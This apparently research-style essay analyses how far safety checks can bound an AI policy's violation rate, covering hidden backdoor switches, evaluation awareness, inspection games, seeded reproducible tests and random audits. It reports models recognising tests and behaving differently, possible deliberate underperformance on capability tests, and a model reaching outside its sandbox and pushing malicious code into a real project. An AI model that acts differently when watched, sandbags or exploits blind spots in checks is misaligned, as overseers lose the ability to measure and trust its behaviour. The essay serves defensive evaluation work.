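Suppose the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the model breaks the limit exactly when the switch is on, so L = 1. With ε = 0.001, δ_use = 0.5 and 100 checks, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The estimate of the violation rate will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average.

The proof compares two models. One has no switch and never breaks the limit, while the other has the switch and breaks the limit in half of its real tasks. All 100 checks miss the trigger with probability 0.999^100, or 90.5%, and the two models then produce the same outputs, so the checker has to report the same figure for both. Reporting 0% is right for the safe model and 50 points wrong for the unsafe one, reporting 50% reverses the errors, and reporting 25% is 25 points wrong for each. No figure has an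 average error below 25 points over the two models. Since the checks all miss the trigger 90.5% of the time, the checker's expected error, averaged over the two models, is at least about 23 points. This is twice the bound in the theorem, because Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

| Checks (n) | Chance that all miss a trigger with ε = 0.001 | Minimum expected error, ε = 0.001 | Minimum expected error, ε = 0 |
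|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.006 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | less than 0.00001 | 0.125 |

More checks can catch a trigger that D produces once in a thousand draws. They don't help with the switch in the last column, which, like Volkswagen's, is never on during a check.

A checker might do better by choosing each input based on earlier answers, including inputs that D would never produce. For this case, Srivastava scatters the trigger set at random, so every input has the same chance ε of belonging to it. No strategy then does better than guessing, and n queries find the trigger with probability at most nε. The expected error is at least (εL/4)·(1 − nε), which is about 0.0002 with the numbers above, or one five-hundredth of the earlier figure. The bound is so much weaker because inputs in use also hit a scattered trigger with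 an average probability of only ε. Srivastava notes that δ_use can be far above ε in this setting only if whatever produces the inputs in use has information about the trigger that the checker lacks. Researchers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a model whose trigger no efficient tester can find by querying it.

The missing information need not be secret, though. Anyone who drove a Volkswagen on a public road supplied it. If a language model's switch responds to a feature that real tasks have and tests lack, a checker with a collection of real tasks could trigger the switch by running them, without knowing what the feature is.

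A checker who can read the model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small classifier that guesses from that activity whether the switch is on. Suppose the probe fires in 90% of cases when the switch is on and in 5% when it is off. If it fires on 30% of real tasks, then the switch is on in (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 29%, of them. With 3,000 real tasks, this estimate has a standard error of at most about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a switch that is on in a third of real use but too large to measure one that is on in 0.1%. The checker also needs to know the probe's two firing rates, and measuring them requires examples with the switch on. Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the full loss in use this way, but the proof treats all the evaluation samples as informative about the loss with the switch on. When the trigger is rare, almost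 none of the samples from D are, so the stated sample size is too small.

These results are all worst cases over possible models, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models contain such a switch. The theorems also assume that the model reveals nothing about the switch while it is off. A real model might well reveal something, for instance by writing in its reasoning that a task looks like a test.

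### Catching the trigger at the time of use

The prospects are better for a defender who watches the model in use and has to judge one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender, for functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function.
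2. Chance draws one input from D to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of D.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender has a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from D along with the function's answers, but it cannot see the other function for comparison.

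The random draw in step 2 makes a defence possible. Suppose the functions allowed are those that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing the original function, the attacker could make the original answer 1 on the trigger and the altered function answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function with a single 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. This trick fails when the attacker must commit to the original function before the trigger is drawn.

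The defender relearns the function from examples drawn from D, uses the result to predict the answer on the input in question, and raises an alarm if the function's actual answer is different. The altered function almost always agrees with the original, so a modest set of examples will probably contain none of the altered answers, and the prediction will match the original function. The sample must be large enough to give good predictions but small enough that it probably misses the altered answers.

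How well this works depends on how hard the functions are to learn. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in a class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With VC dimension d, a known method predicts the answer on a new input from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. With 10,000 examples, the prediction error is at most 1% and the chance that the examples include an altered answer is at most 1%, so the defender is wrong at most 2% of the time. Christiano and colleagues improve on this by taking a majority vote over repeated predictions, each from new examples, which lets the defender use larger samples. The chance of failure then falls to the order of d·ε, here about one in 10,000. They also prove that no defence can improve on this by more than a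 constant factor. If a class is flexible enough that an attacker can change any single answer without changing the rest, the other answers carry no information about the trigger.

The computation a defence needs depends on the class of functions. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. Large neural networks are closer to these circuits than to the decision trees. Their VC dimension is usually at least on the order of their parameter count, so for a network with a billion parameters the guarantee would apply only when ε is well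 below one in a billion. Trained networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, so a defence might work in practice even where the theorem gives no guarantee.

A policy that recognises checks also falls outside the game's rules. If D is the check distribution, the trigger is some feature of real use rather than a random draw from D. If D is the distribution in use, the trigger is present in a large share of inputs, so the altered function differs from a safe one on far more than a small fraction ε of them. The defender would then learn the altered behaviour as normal. The theorem covers a rare trigger hidden among ordinary inputs, but in Volkswagen's cars the trigger was nearly all ordinary driving.

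### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is the usual name for a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Srivastava's switch also requires the model to behave differently when it recognises a test, which a model with this ability may not do.

Current models often recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. When asked directly, every model AISI tested could reliably tell the institute's test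 scenarios from real deployment data.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also found in its own tests that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

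Counting such remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5 had significant awareness of evaluations and did not always put it into words. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model with Astra's ability could presumably work out that a scenario is artificial without writing anything that shows it.

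### Acting on the recognition

It is harder to measure whether recognition changes behaviour, because the researcher needs to know what the same model would have done without it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic tried to suppress the recognition inside the model in 2025. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and these patterns had grown stronger during training. When the researchers damped them during test scenarios, the model voiced its suspicions much less often, and in some scenarios it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained some of the improvement but not all. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of ethical principles. The motive doesn't matter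 for a bound on D(B), because the violation rate measured in the test is too low either way.

For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity examined each test transcript, and Anthropic then had a judge model score it. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the tested model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company published almost nothing on how the choices changed. The tests understate the model's violation rate if recognizing them made it more careful, and overstate it if the model became more reckless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

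This uncertainty can easily be larger than the sampling error. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment) in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If the scenarios were independent draws, the 3.1% would have a margin of sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points as an estimate of the true rate for such tests. We would still not know how much of the improvement carries over to work that the model classifies as real.

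OpenAI, however, compared tests with real use directly and found that models behaved worse in the tests. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models on a safety test of whether a model respects warnings, and matched the test cases with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases but only 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

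The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. They respected the warning in 46.1% of test attempts overall. This rose to 61.3% when they guessed the purpose correctly, and fell to 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, where ignoring the text would be the right answer. These groups were not assigned at random, and the cases with an obvious purpose may also have been easier. The matching between test and real cases was also approximate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking models, but its rates were wrong, and a bound on Q(B) needs the rates.

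In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because it is reluctant to do what the test asks or because a low score would improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. The testers' upper bound on what the model can do would then be too low, however many attempts they sampled.

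Models also make the opposite mistake and take real situations for tests. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Newer models attacked less in such replays, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026),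 Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

### How realistic a check has to be

An obvious response is to make checks look more like real use. A short calculation shows how closely they would have to match. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an input comes from D or from Q, with everything the policy can observe about its surroundings counted as part of the input. Someone guesses "use" if the input is in B and "check" if it is not. The guess is right with probability

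½·Q(B) + ½·(1 − D(B)).

If no method of guessing can be right with probability above a, this expression is at most a, and so

Q(B) ≤ D(B) + 2a − 1.

If the best possible guesser can tell whether an input is a check 55% of the time, the violation rate in use is at most 10 percentage points above the rate in the checks. To keep the difference within 0.1 points, the best guesser must be right no more than 50.05% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about six million trials to measure even one guesser's accuracy that precisely.

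The limit also has to hold for every method the policy might use to tell the inputs apart, not only the ones a researcher has tried. Asking a model to sort tests from real tasks can show that a is high, but a poor result would not show that a is low, since the model might have performed below its ability. AISI found that every model could sort them reliably, so a is near 1 and the inequality gives no protection.

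Models are less likely to consider whether they are being tested when the simulation is more realistic. AISI simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models in that simulation considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in Petri, the open-source testing framework it was built on. OpenAI goes further by starting its simulations from real conversations with identifying details removed. A second language model simulates replies from the tools the agent calls, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal the simulation. It expects the problem to return with each generation because newer models spot flaws that older ones missed. A checker who audits the policy's real work afterwards doesn't have to simulate anything, but the policy may still behave differently if it can predict which work the checker will examine.

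## Does randomising the check distribution restore a bound?

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel passed because the benchmark drew only numbers between 0 and 1, and Volkswagen's cars passed because the official test always followed the same schedule. Both results depended on a check distribution that was fixed and known. A checker can try to make the checks unpredictable in three ways. Drawing inputs at random from a fixed distribution D does not strengthen the zero-failure bound, which already assumes random inputs. Picking D at random from several candidates covers more inputs but gives the same kind of guarantee. Keeping D secret protects only until the results reveal it.

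### Picking the distribution at random

Suppose a checker has K candidate distributions. Before each check, the checker picks candidate Dᵢ with probability wᵢ and then draws an input from it. The probability of drawing input x is

D̄(x) = Σ wᵢ·Dᵢ(x),

the weighted average of the candidates. If the checker repeats both steps for every check, the checks are independent draws from D̄, just as if D̄ had been the only distribution from the start. A clean run of 3,000 checks shows with 95% confidence that D̄(B) is at most 0.1%, and nothing more.

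A bound on the average D̄(B) still implies a weaker bound for each candidate. D̄(B) is at least wᵢ·Dᵢ(B), so the violation rate under Dᵢ is at most D̄(B)/wᵢ. With ten equally likely candidates, an average of 0.1% allows at most 1% under any one of them. If the inputs in use follow some mixture of the ten, Q(B) is also at most 1%, even if an adversary chooses the mixture.

Randomising among a set of test distributions doesn't cover inputs that none of them produces. On the ReLU problem, every table in the four fixed test distributions that Zhang and colleagues use is either all positive or all negative. A kernel could check only the first number, then return the whole table unchanged if that number is positive and return zeros if it is negative. This kernel would pass any random mix of the four distributions but fail on nearly every table with mixed signs.

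A checker may pick one candidate at the start and use it for the whole run, for instance because each candidate needs its own simulator. Against a fixed violation set B, this is never more likely to detect a violation than picking afresh for each check, and it can be far less likely. Let pᵢ = Dᵢ(B). All n checks miss B with probability Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n if the checker keeps one candidate, and with probability (1 − Σ wᵢpᵢ)^n if it picks afresh each time. The first probability is at least as large as the second because (1 − p)^n is convex, so its average over several values of p is at least its value at their average.

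Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, one of which hits B 1% of the time while the other never does.

| How the checker uses the two distributions | Chance that 1,000 checks all miss B |
|---|---|
| Picks one at random for the whole run | 50% |
| Picks one at random for each check | 0.67% |
| Draws exactly 500 inputs from each | 0.66% |

Half of the runs in the top row use the distribution that never hits B, so no number of checks would help them. The bottom row shows that the choice of distribution need not be random. Against a fixed B, giving each candidate distribution a set share of the checks always works at least as well as picking one at random.

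A run that uses one candidate also provides very little information about D̄. Suppose B contains everything that one of a hundred candidates produces and nothing that the others produce. Then D̄(B) is 1%, but 99% of runs will be clean, whether they contain ten checks or ten million. Because all the checks in a run depend on the same choice of candidate, the whole run may count as only one draw for a bound on D̄(B).

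### A game between the checker and the policy

Randomness matters more when B is not fixed. Suppose a policy can adapt to the way a checker selects inputs, but can't predict which inputs will come up. We can treat this as a game:

1. The checker chooses D and announces it.
2. The policy chooses a violation set B from a permitted family of sets.
3. The checker draws an input from D and detects the violation if the input is in B.

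Training that rewards violations but penalises the ones a checker catches can select B in the same way, even if the policy doesn't plan anything.

The checker wants D(B) to be large and the policy wants it to be small. The value of the game is

v = max over D of (min over permitted B of D(B)),

which is the largest detection probability that the checker can secure per check. A checker who makes n independent draws from the best D will miss any permitted B with probability at most (1 − v)^n. When v is small, about 3/v checks are enough for a 95% chance of detection.

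If B can be any single input out of N, the best D is uniform, which hits B with probability 1/N whichever input it is. No other D can guarantee more, because the N probabilities add up to 1 and so at least one input has probability 1/N or less. The policy can put its violation there. If B must contain at least k inputs, the same argument applied to the k least likely inputs gives v = k/N.

Sometimes the checker knows more about the shape of B. Suppose the inputs fall into K known regions, and the policy must break the limit throughout at least one of them. The checker can then pick a region uniformly at random and test any input in it, so v = 1/K.

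| What the policy may choose as B | Value v | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that 3,000 checks detect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input in a million | 0.0001% | 3 million | 0.3% |
| 100 inputs in a million | 0.01% | 30,000 | 26% |
| 1,000 inputs in a million | 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| One of 20 known regions | 5% | 59 | nearly 100% |

The result for known regions depends on the strong assumption that a check on a region will detect any violation there. Suppose the regions are 20 topics, and the policy breaks the limit only when a prompt on one topic contains a certain phrase. If 1% of that topic's prompts contain the phrase, a check detects the violation with probability 0.05%, not 5%.

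On a continuous domain, such as all possible positions of a robot arm, v is zero unless B has a minimum size. If we divide the domain into m pieces, at least one piece has a probability of 1/m or less under any D the checker chooses, and the policy can place B inside it. Since m can be as large as we like, the checker can't guarantee any detection probability above zero. If B must fill at least a fraction μ of the domain's volume, sampling uniformly by volume guarantees a detection probability of μ.

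### Can a cleverer plan do better?

Instead of drawing inputs independently, the checker could avoid repeats, which helps when there are few inputs. If one of ten inputs is bad, ten independent draws find it 65% of the time, while testing all ten always finds it. For 3,000 checks among a million inputs, the difference is negligible. The checker could also choose each input based on earlier results.

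Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977, shows that no such plan can achieve much. It treats any randomised method as a random choice among non-random ones. If every non-random method does badly on average over some probability distribution of problems, then every randomised method does too. Each randomised method must therefore do badly on at least one problem.

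Here, each problem is a possible location of the bad input. If that location is chosen uniformly at random among N inputs, any fixed list of n different inputs contains it with probability n/N. Adapting to earlier results doesn't help, because every check returns a pass until one finds the bad input. By Yao's principle, no plan of 3,000 checks can guarantee more than a 0.3% chance of finding one bad input in a million. Srivastava used the same principle to prove the bound for checkers who choose each query after seeing earlier answers.

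The hardest distribution of problems can depend on how reliable the method has to be. Ben-David and Blais explain in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* that problems hard for a method that must usually be right may be trivial for one that only has to do slightly better than guessing. A developer who plants faults to test a checker should therefore choose faults that suit the required confidence level.

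Yao's principle follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which also implies that the checker can publish the best D without being worse off, as long as the draws remain unpredictable. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side benefits from seeing the other's probabilities before choosing, as Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) note in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*.

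Secretly picking one D from a list of candidates is no better than drawing openly from their average, D̄. If the policy knows the list but not the pick, this is the one-distribution-per-run scheme, which detects any given B at most as often as fresh draws from D̄. If the policy doesn't know the list either, secrecy may help in practice, but it doesn't improve the bound, because nobody can calculate the probability that the policy's violations avoid the secret distribution.

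### What inspection games add

Researchers have studied such contests since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on arms inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules it may want to break. The violations in these models can differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to detect.

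In *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels*, Milošević, Dahan and colleagues (2019) studied an operator with too few sensors to monitor every part of a network. An attacker picks one part, and an undetected attack does the operator more harm in some parts than in others. Their formula also works for a checker who can test one of three regions and whose test always detects a violation in that region. Suppose an undetected violation causes a loss of 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the region.

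| Cost of an undetected violation | Chance of a check under the best plan | Expected loss under the best plan | Expected loss if all regions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The best plan halves the worst expected loss, from 0.67 to 0.33. It also leaves the region where a violation does the least damage unchecked, because a certain loss of 0.1 is less than an expected loss of 0.33. A policy could break the limit there every time without detection, so the plan bounds the expected loss but not the violation rate.

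The models make different predictions about where violations will occur. In this example, the attacker targets the region worth 0.5 twice as often as the one worth 1, because the operator guards the more valuable region more heavily. Avenhaus reports that in arms-control models with different classes of material, inspections and violations both concentrate where violations benefit the violator most. A checker would be unwise to stop checking a region because one of these models predicts few violations there.

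Verifiers can also miss violations in the inputs they test. Bahamondes and Dahan's game gives each hiding place its own detection rate rᵢ, the chance that an inspection finds an item hidden there. With one inspection and one hidden item, the best plan inspects each place with probability proportional to 1/rᵢ, and the value is

v = 1/Σ(1/rᵢ).

Suppose a verifier detects 90% of violations in one region and only 10% in another. The checker should put 90% of the checks in the weak region, which gives v = 9%. An even split would catch only 5% of violations if the policy committed them all in the weak region. Raising the weak rate from 10% to 50% would increase v to 32%, while making the strong rate perfect would leave v at about 9%. If the verifier detects no violations in some region, v is zero.

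One check may also cover several places. In *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017) consider detectors that each monitor several pipes. If c detector positions are enough to cover the whole network, an inspector with b detectors can rotate them at random among those positions and detect an expected share of at least b/c of the attacks, whatever the attacker does. In one network with 34 pipes, four positions covered everything, so three detectors guaranteed an expected share of at least 75%. For regions that don't overlap, c equals K, and a single check gives 1/K as before.

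Dahan and colleagues also proved that when both sides play their best strategies, the expected share of attacks detected doesn't depend on the number of attacks. This holds as long as the attacker can spread them out so that no single detector position covers two. A checker in the same situation can choose the best plan without knowing how many regions the policy will use.

When the list of permitted violation sets is finite, linear programming can find v by choosing the probabilities D(x) that make the smallest D(B) as large as possible, but the list can be too long for this to be practical. For a network with 200 positions and 200 parts, ten detectors and ten attacks, the programs have about 24 quadrillion variables and constraints. Dahan and colleagues' covering method avoids programs of this size, and they calculated that on 13 water networks it lost at most 6.7% of the best achievable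 detection rate. The calculation is harder if detectors can both overlap and fail. For that case, Bahamondes and Dahan (2024) proved in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* that even finding the best positions against a known attack strategy is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known, so they developed approximate methods.

### Deterring violations

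Inspectors usually want to deter violations as well as find them. Suppose an undetected violation gains G, a detected one costs P, and obeying the rules gains nothing. Breaking them pays on average only if the detection probability is below

G/(G + P).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, any detection probability above 10% makes obeying the bound the better choice. With 3,000 checks and one bad input in a million, the detection probability is 0.3%, so the penalty would have to be more than 330 times the gain. Deterrence also requires a policy that responds to expected penalties, and training may not produce one if the checks almost never catch a violation.

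Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A passenger who always pays loses the fare, and one who never pays loses the fine when inspected. The two costs are equal on average if the chance of an inspection is the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 would require inspecting 5% of passengers. In theory, the fines should then cover the cost of the inspectors. The actual inspection rate was close to the one the formula gives, but according to the city treasurer, the fines covered only about half the cost.

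One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check any tickets. The random schedule fails against these passengers, and random checks would fail in the same way against a policy that recognises tests, however unpredictable the test inputs are.

Announcing the inspection plan can even help the inspector when the two sides' interests are not completely opposed, for example because false alarms harm both. If the inspected party always obeyed, inspections would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would want to stop, and the inspected party would then gain from violating again. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly commits to a suitable plan in advance can make obedience stable. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. An AI developer is similarly tempted to cut back on checks after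 a series of clean runs, and a public commitment would make that harder.

### What unpredictable checks guarantee

If a policy can't predict the draws, its violation set can't depend on them. This restores the second assumption behind the sampled bound, that the policy is independent of the sampled checks. If every permitted B has probability at least p under D, then v is at least p, and the miss probability (1 − v)^n gives the original bound, that D(B) is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

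Violation sets smaller than that remain possible. To rule out violations altogether, the checker needs a lower limit on the size of B. A clean run can't provide that limit, so it has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a reason to believe that any fault affects a whole region. In the million-state example, uniform sampling is already the best strategy in the game, so no other D would make a single faulty state easier to find. The policy can exploit even one faulty state if it can reach it.

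### When feedback reveals the secret

Keeping the checked region secret helps least when the region never changes. Suppose a checker secretly picks one of ten regions at random and tests only that region in every round of training. A policy that breaks the limit in a single region has a 90% chance of passing the first round. Passing means that the region is unchecked, so training can keep the violation there indefinitely. If the checker instead picked again each round, it would have a 10% chance of detecting the violation each time and a 90% chance of detecting it within 22 rounds.

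Reusing a sample of inputs also leaks information, as the earlier formulas for repeated checks show. Drawing fresh inputs for each check prevents this. A policy may still learn D from the old inputs, but D can be public anyway.

The problem is worse if the policy can see which of its outputs the checker has sampled. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies a sampler that keeps a random part of a data stream while an adversary watches. Woodruff and Zhou use its example of an attack on the median, in which the adversary sends a number from the middle of the available range each time. If the sampler keeps the number, all later numbers will be larger. Otherwise, they will be smaller. Every number in the final sample is therefore smaller than every number outside it. A sampler that randomly keeps each number with probability 1% ends up with roughly the lowest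 1% of the stream.

This attack halves the available range at each step, so 1,000 steps require numbers with about 1,000 binary digits. With fewer possible numbers, the adversary soon can't halve the range any further. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that a sample stays representative if its size is of order ln(R)/ε², where R is the number of sets whose shares the sample must estimate and ε is the permitted error. This holds even if the adversary sees the sample at every step.

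For a million possible sets, ln(R) is only about 14, so watching the sampler gives the adversary a limited advantage. Measuring rare violations this way still requires a large sample, on the order of 14 million for an error of 0.001.

### Making unpredictable checks reproducible

Other researchers need to be able to repeat a check, which seems to conflict with keeping it unpredictable. Programs usually generate random inputs from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence, and programmers often fix the seed in the test code so that every run uses the same inputs. If the policy or its developer can read that seed before training ends, the check becomes a fixed list of inputs that the policy can learn.

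The draws have to be unpredictable only until the policy is final, so the checker can publish them afterwards. One procedure is:

1. The checker publishes D, the verifier, the number of checks and the rule for passing.
2. The developer freezes the policy and publishes a cryptographic hash of its parameters and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one.
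3. At a time announced in advance, a public source that neither side controls produces the seed. This could be a lottery draw or a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers.
4. The checker generates the inputs from the seed, runs the checks, and publishes the seed and all the results.

Anyone with access to the policy can then confirm that it matches the hash and rerun the same checks. The published seed also shows that the checker did not choose convenient inputs.

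If there is no suitable public source, the checker can choose a seed in private and publish its hash before the developer freezes the policy. The checker reveals the seed afterwards, and anyone can check it against the hash. This prevents the developer from training on the inputs and the checker from switching seeds after seeing the policy. The seed must be long enough that the developer can't find it by hashing every possibility. That search would be quick for a number below a million but is infeasible for 256 random bits.

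A private seed doesn't help if the developer and the checker work together. A company that picks its own seed can train on the inputs that seed produces, or freeze the policy and then try seeds until one gives a clean run. A policy with a violation rate of 0.1% passes 3,000 checks about 5% of the time, so trying 14 seeds gives the company slightly better than even odds of a clean run. Taking the seed from a public draw held after the policy is frozen prevents this.

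Developers could still freeze many policies, test them all and announce only one that passed. To prevent this, the checker should keep a public register of every frozen policy and its result, and divide δ by the number of attempts the developer plans to make. If a developer abandons a test after seeing the seed, the checker should record the test as a failure.

An exact rerun of a language model also requires the random seeds used to pick its words. Even with those, small differences in how processors round numbers can change an answer, so the checker should also publish the original outputs. Outsiders without access to the model can then confirm that the inputs follow from the seed used to draw the checks, and score the published answers again. They would still have to rely on an auditor with access to the model to confirm that the answers came from the frozen policy.

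Once the seed is public, developers can train later policies on the inputs it generates, so each new version needs a new seed, although the checker can keep the same D. A new seed is also needed if the developer fine-tunes the frozen policy or changes its settings before deployment, because the hash no longer matches and the clean run was on the earlier version.

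## What is guaranteed when checks are drawn from the policy's own behaviour?

A public seed stops a developer from training on the test inputs, but those inputs still come from D, and the policy may meet very different ones in use. In a random audit, the policy acts first, on whatever inputs arise, and an auditor then examines a random sample of its actions. The checks therefore come from Q, so nobody has to estimate how far Q is from D.

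In the million-state case, 3,000 uniform checks usually miss the fault, although the trained policy spends 80% of its steps in faulty states. An auditor who examines each step with probability 1% checks about four steps across four episodes and has a 96% chance of finding a violation.

### How many violations can escape

Suppose the auditor makes a fresh random draw after each action, examines the action with probability a, and recognises every violation it examines. Even if the policy sees all earlier audit results and can follow any strategy, the probability that it commits k violations and the auditor examines none of them is at most (1 − a)^k.

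To prove this, suppose the policy has just committed a violation and all its earlier ones have escaped. Its choice to violate may depend on every past audit, but the draw for this action has not happened yet, so the violation escapes with probability exactly 1 − a. The policy might also have stopped before committing it, which can only lower the chance that this many violations occur and escape. Each further violation therefore multiplies the probability by at most 1 − a, so the probability that k violations occur and all escape is at most (1 − a)^k.

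Summing (1 − a)^k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that, on average, at most (1 − a)/a violations escape before the auditor catches one.

| Audit rate (a) | Chance that a single violation escapes | Expected escapes before the first catch, at most | Violations that give a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

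Suppose a policy takes 300,000 actions, and the auditor examines 1% of them and finds no violations. With 95% confidence, the policy committed fewer than 299 violations, a rate of about 0.1%. The zero-failure bound gives the same rate for any 3,000 clean checks, but here the rate is for actions the policy actually took.

The proof still holds if different policies produced the actions, so the developer can retrain the policy after every audit. The auditor can also stop and report at any time, because the chance that the first 299 violations all escape detection is below 5% however long the record is.

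The number of violations caught among the first k follows a binomial distribution, so an auditor who catches some can still bound the total. At a 1% audit rate, one catch implies fewer than 473 violations with 95% confidence, and five catches imply fewer than 1,049. The auditor can check risky-looking actions more often, but the guarantee then depends on the lowest audit rate, since the policy may concentrate its violations among the actions audited at that rate.

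### One violation set or many

The escape bound applies to a single violation set that the auditor defines before drawing the sample. An auditor may instead want to estimate how often the policy takes many different kinds of action, or may decide what counts as a violation only after reading the sample. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's results on sampling from a stream show how many extra draws this requires.

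If nobody can change the stream in response to the sample, the sample size needed to estimate the share of the stream in each set of a family depends on the family's VC dimension. When an adversary adapts to the sample, a low VC dimension no longer guarantees that a small sample is enough, so the bound for that case uses ln(R) instead, where R is the number of sets.

The attack on the median shows the difference for sets of the form "all numbers up to b". This family can't divide two numbers in every possible way, because no such set contains the larger without the smaller, so its VC dimension is only 1. But if s is the largest number sampled during the attack, the set "all numbers up to s" contains the whole sample and, at a sampling rate of 1%, only about 1% of the stream. The attack succeeds because s depends on the draws, whereas the sample would probably have accurately estimated the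 share of the stream in any one set named in advance.

For one fixed set, an adaptive adversary raises the required sample size by only a constant factor. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's bound requires about 74,000 sampled actions to estimate the share of actions in the set to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, compared with about 18,000 independent draws under Hoeffding's inequality. The same bound requires about 350,000 sampled actions to cover a million sets at once.

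Catching a violation takes fewer checks than measuring how often violations occur. With a million violation sets and a 1% audit rate, the chance that at least one set reaches 1,673 violations with none caught is at most 5%, by a union bound. For a single set, 299 violations are enough to give the same 5% limit. An auditor who defines the violation after seeing the sample has to count every definition they might have chosen as a separate set, so it is better to write the definition down before sampling.

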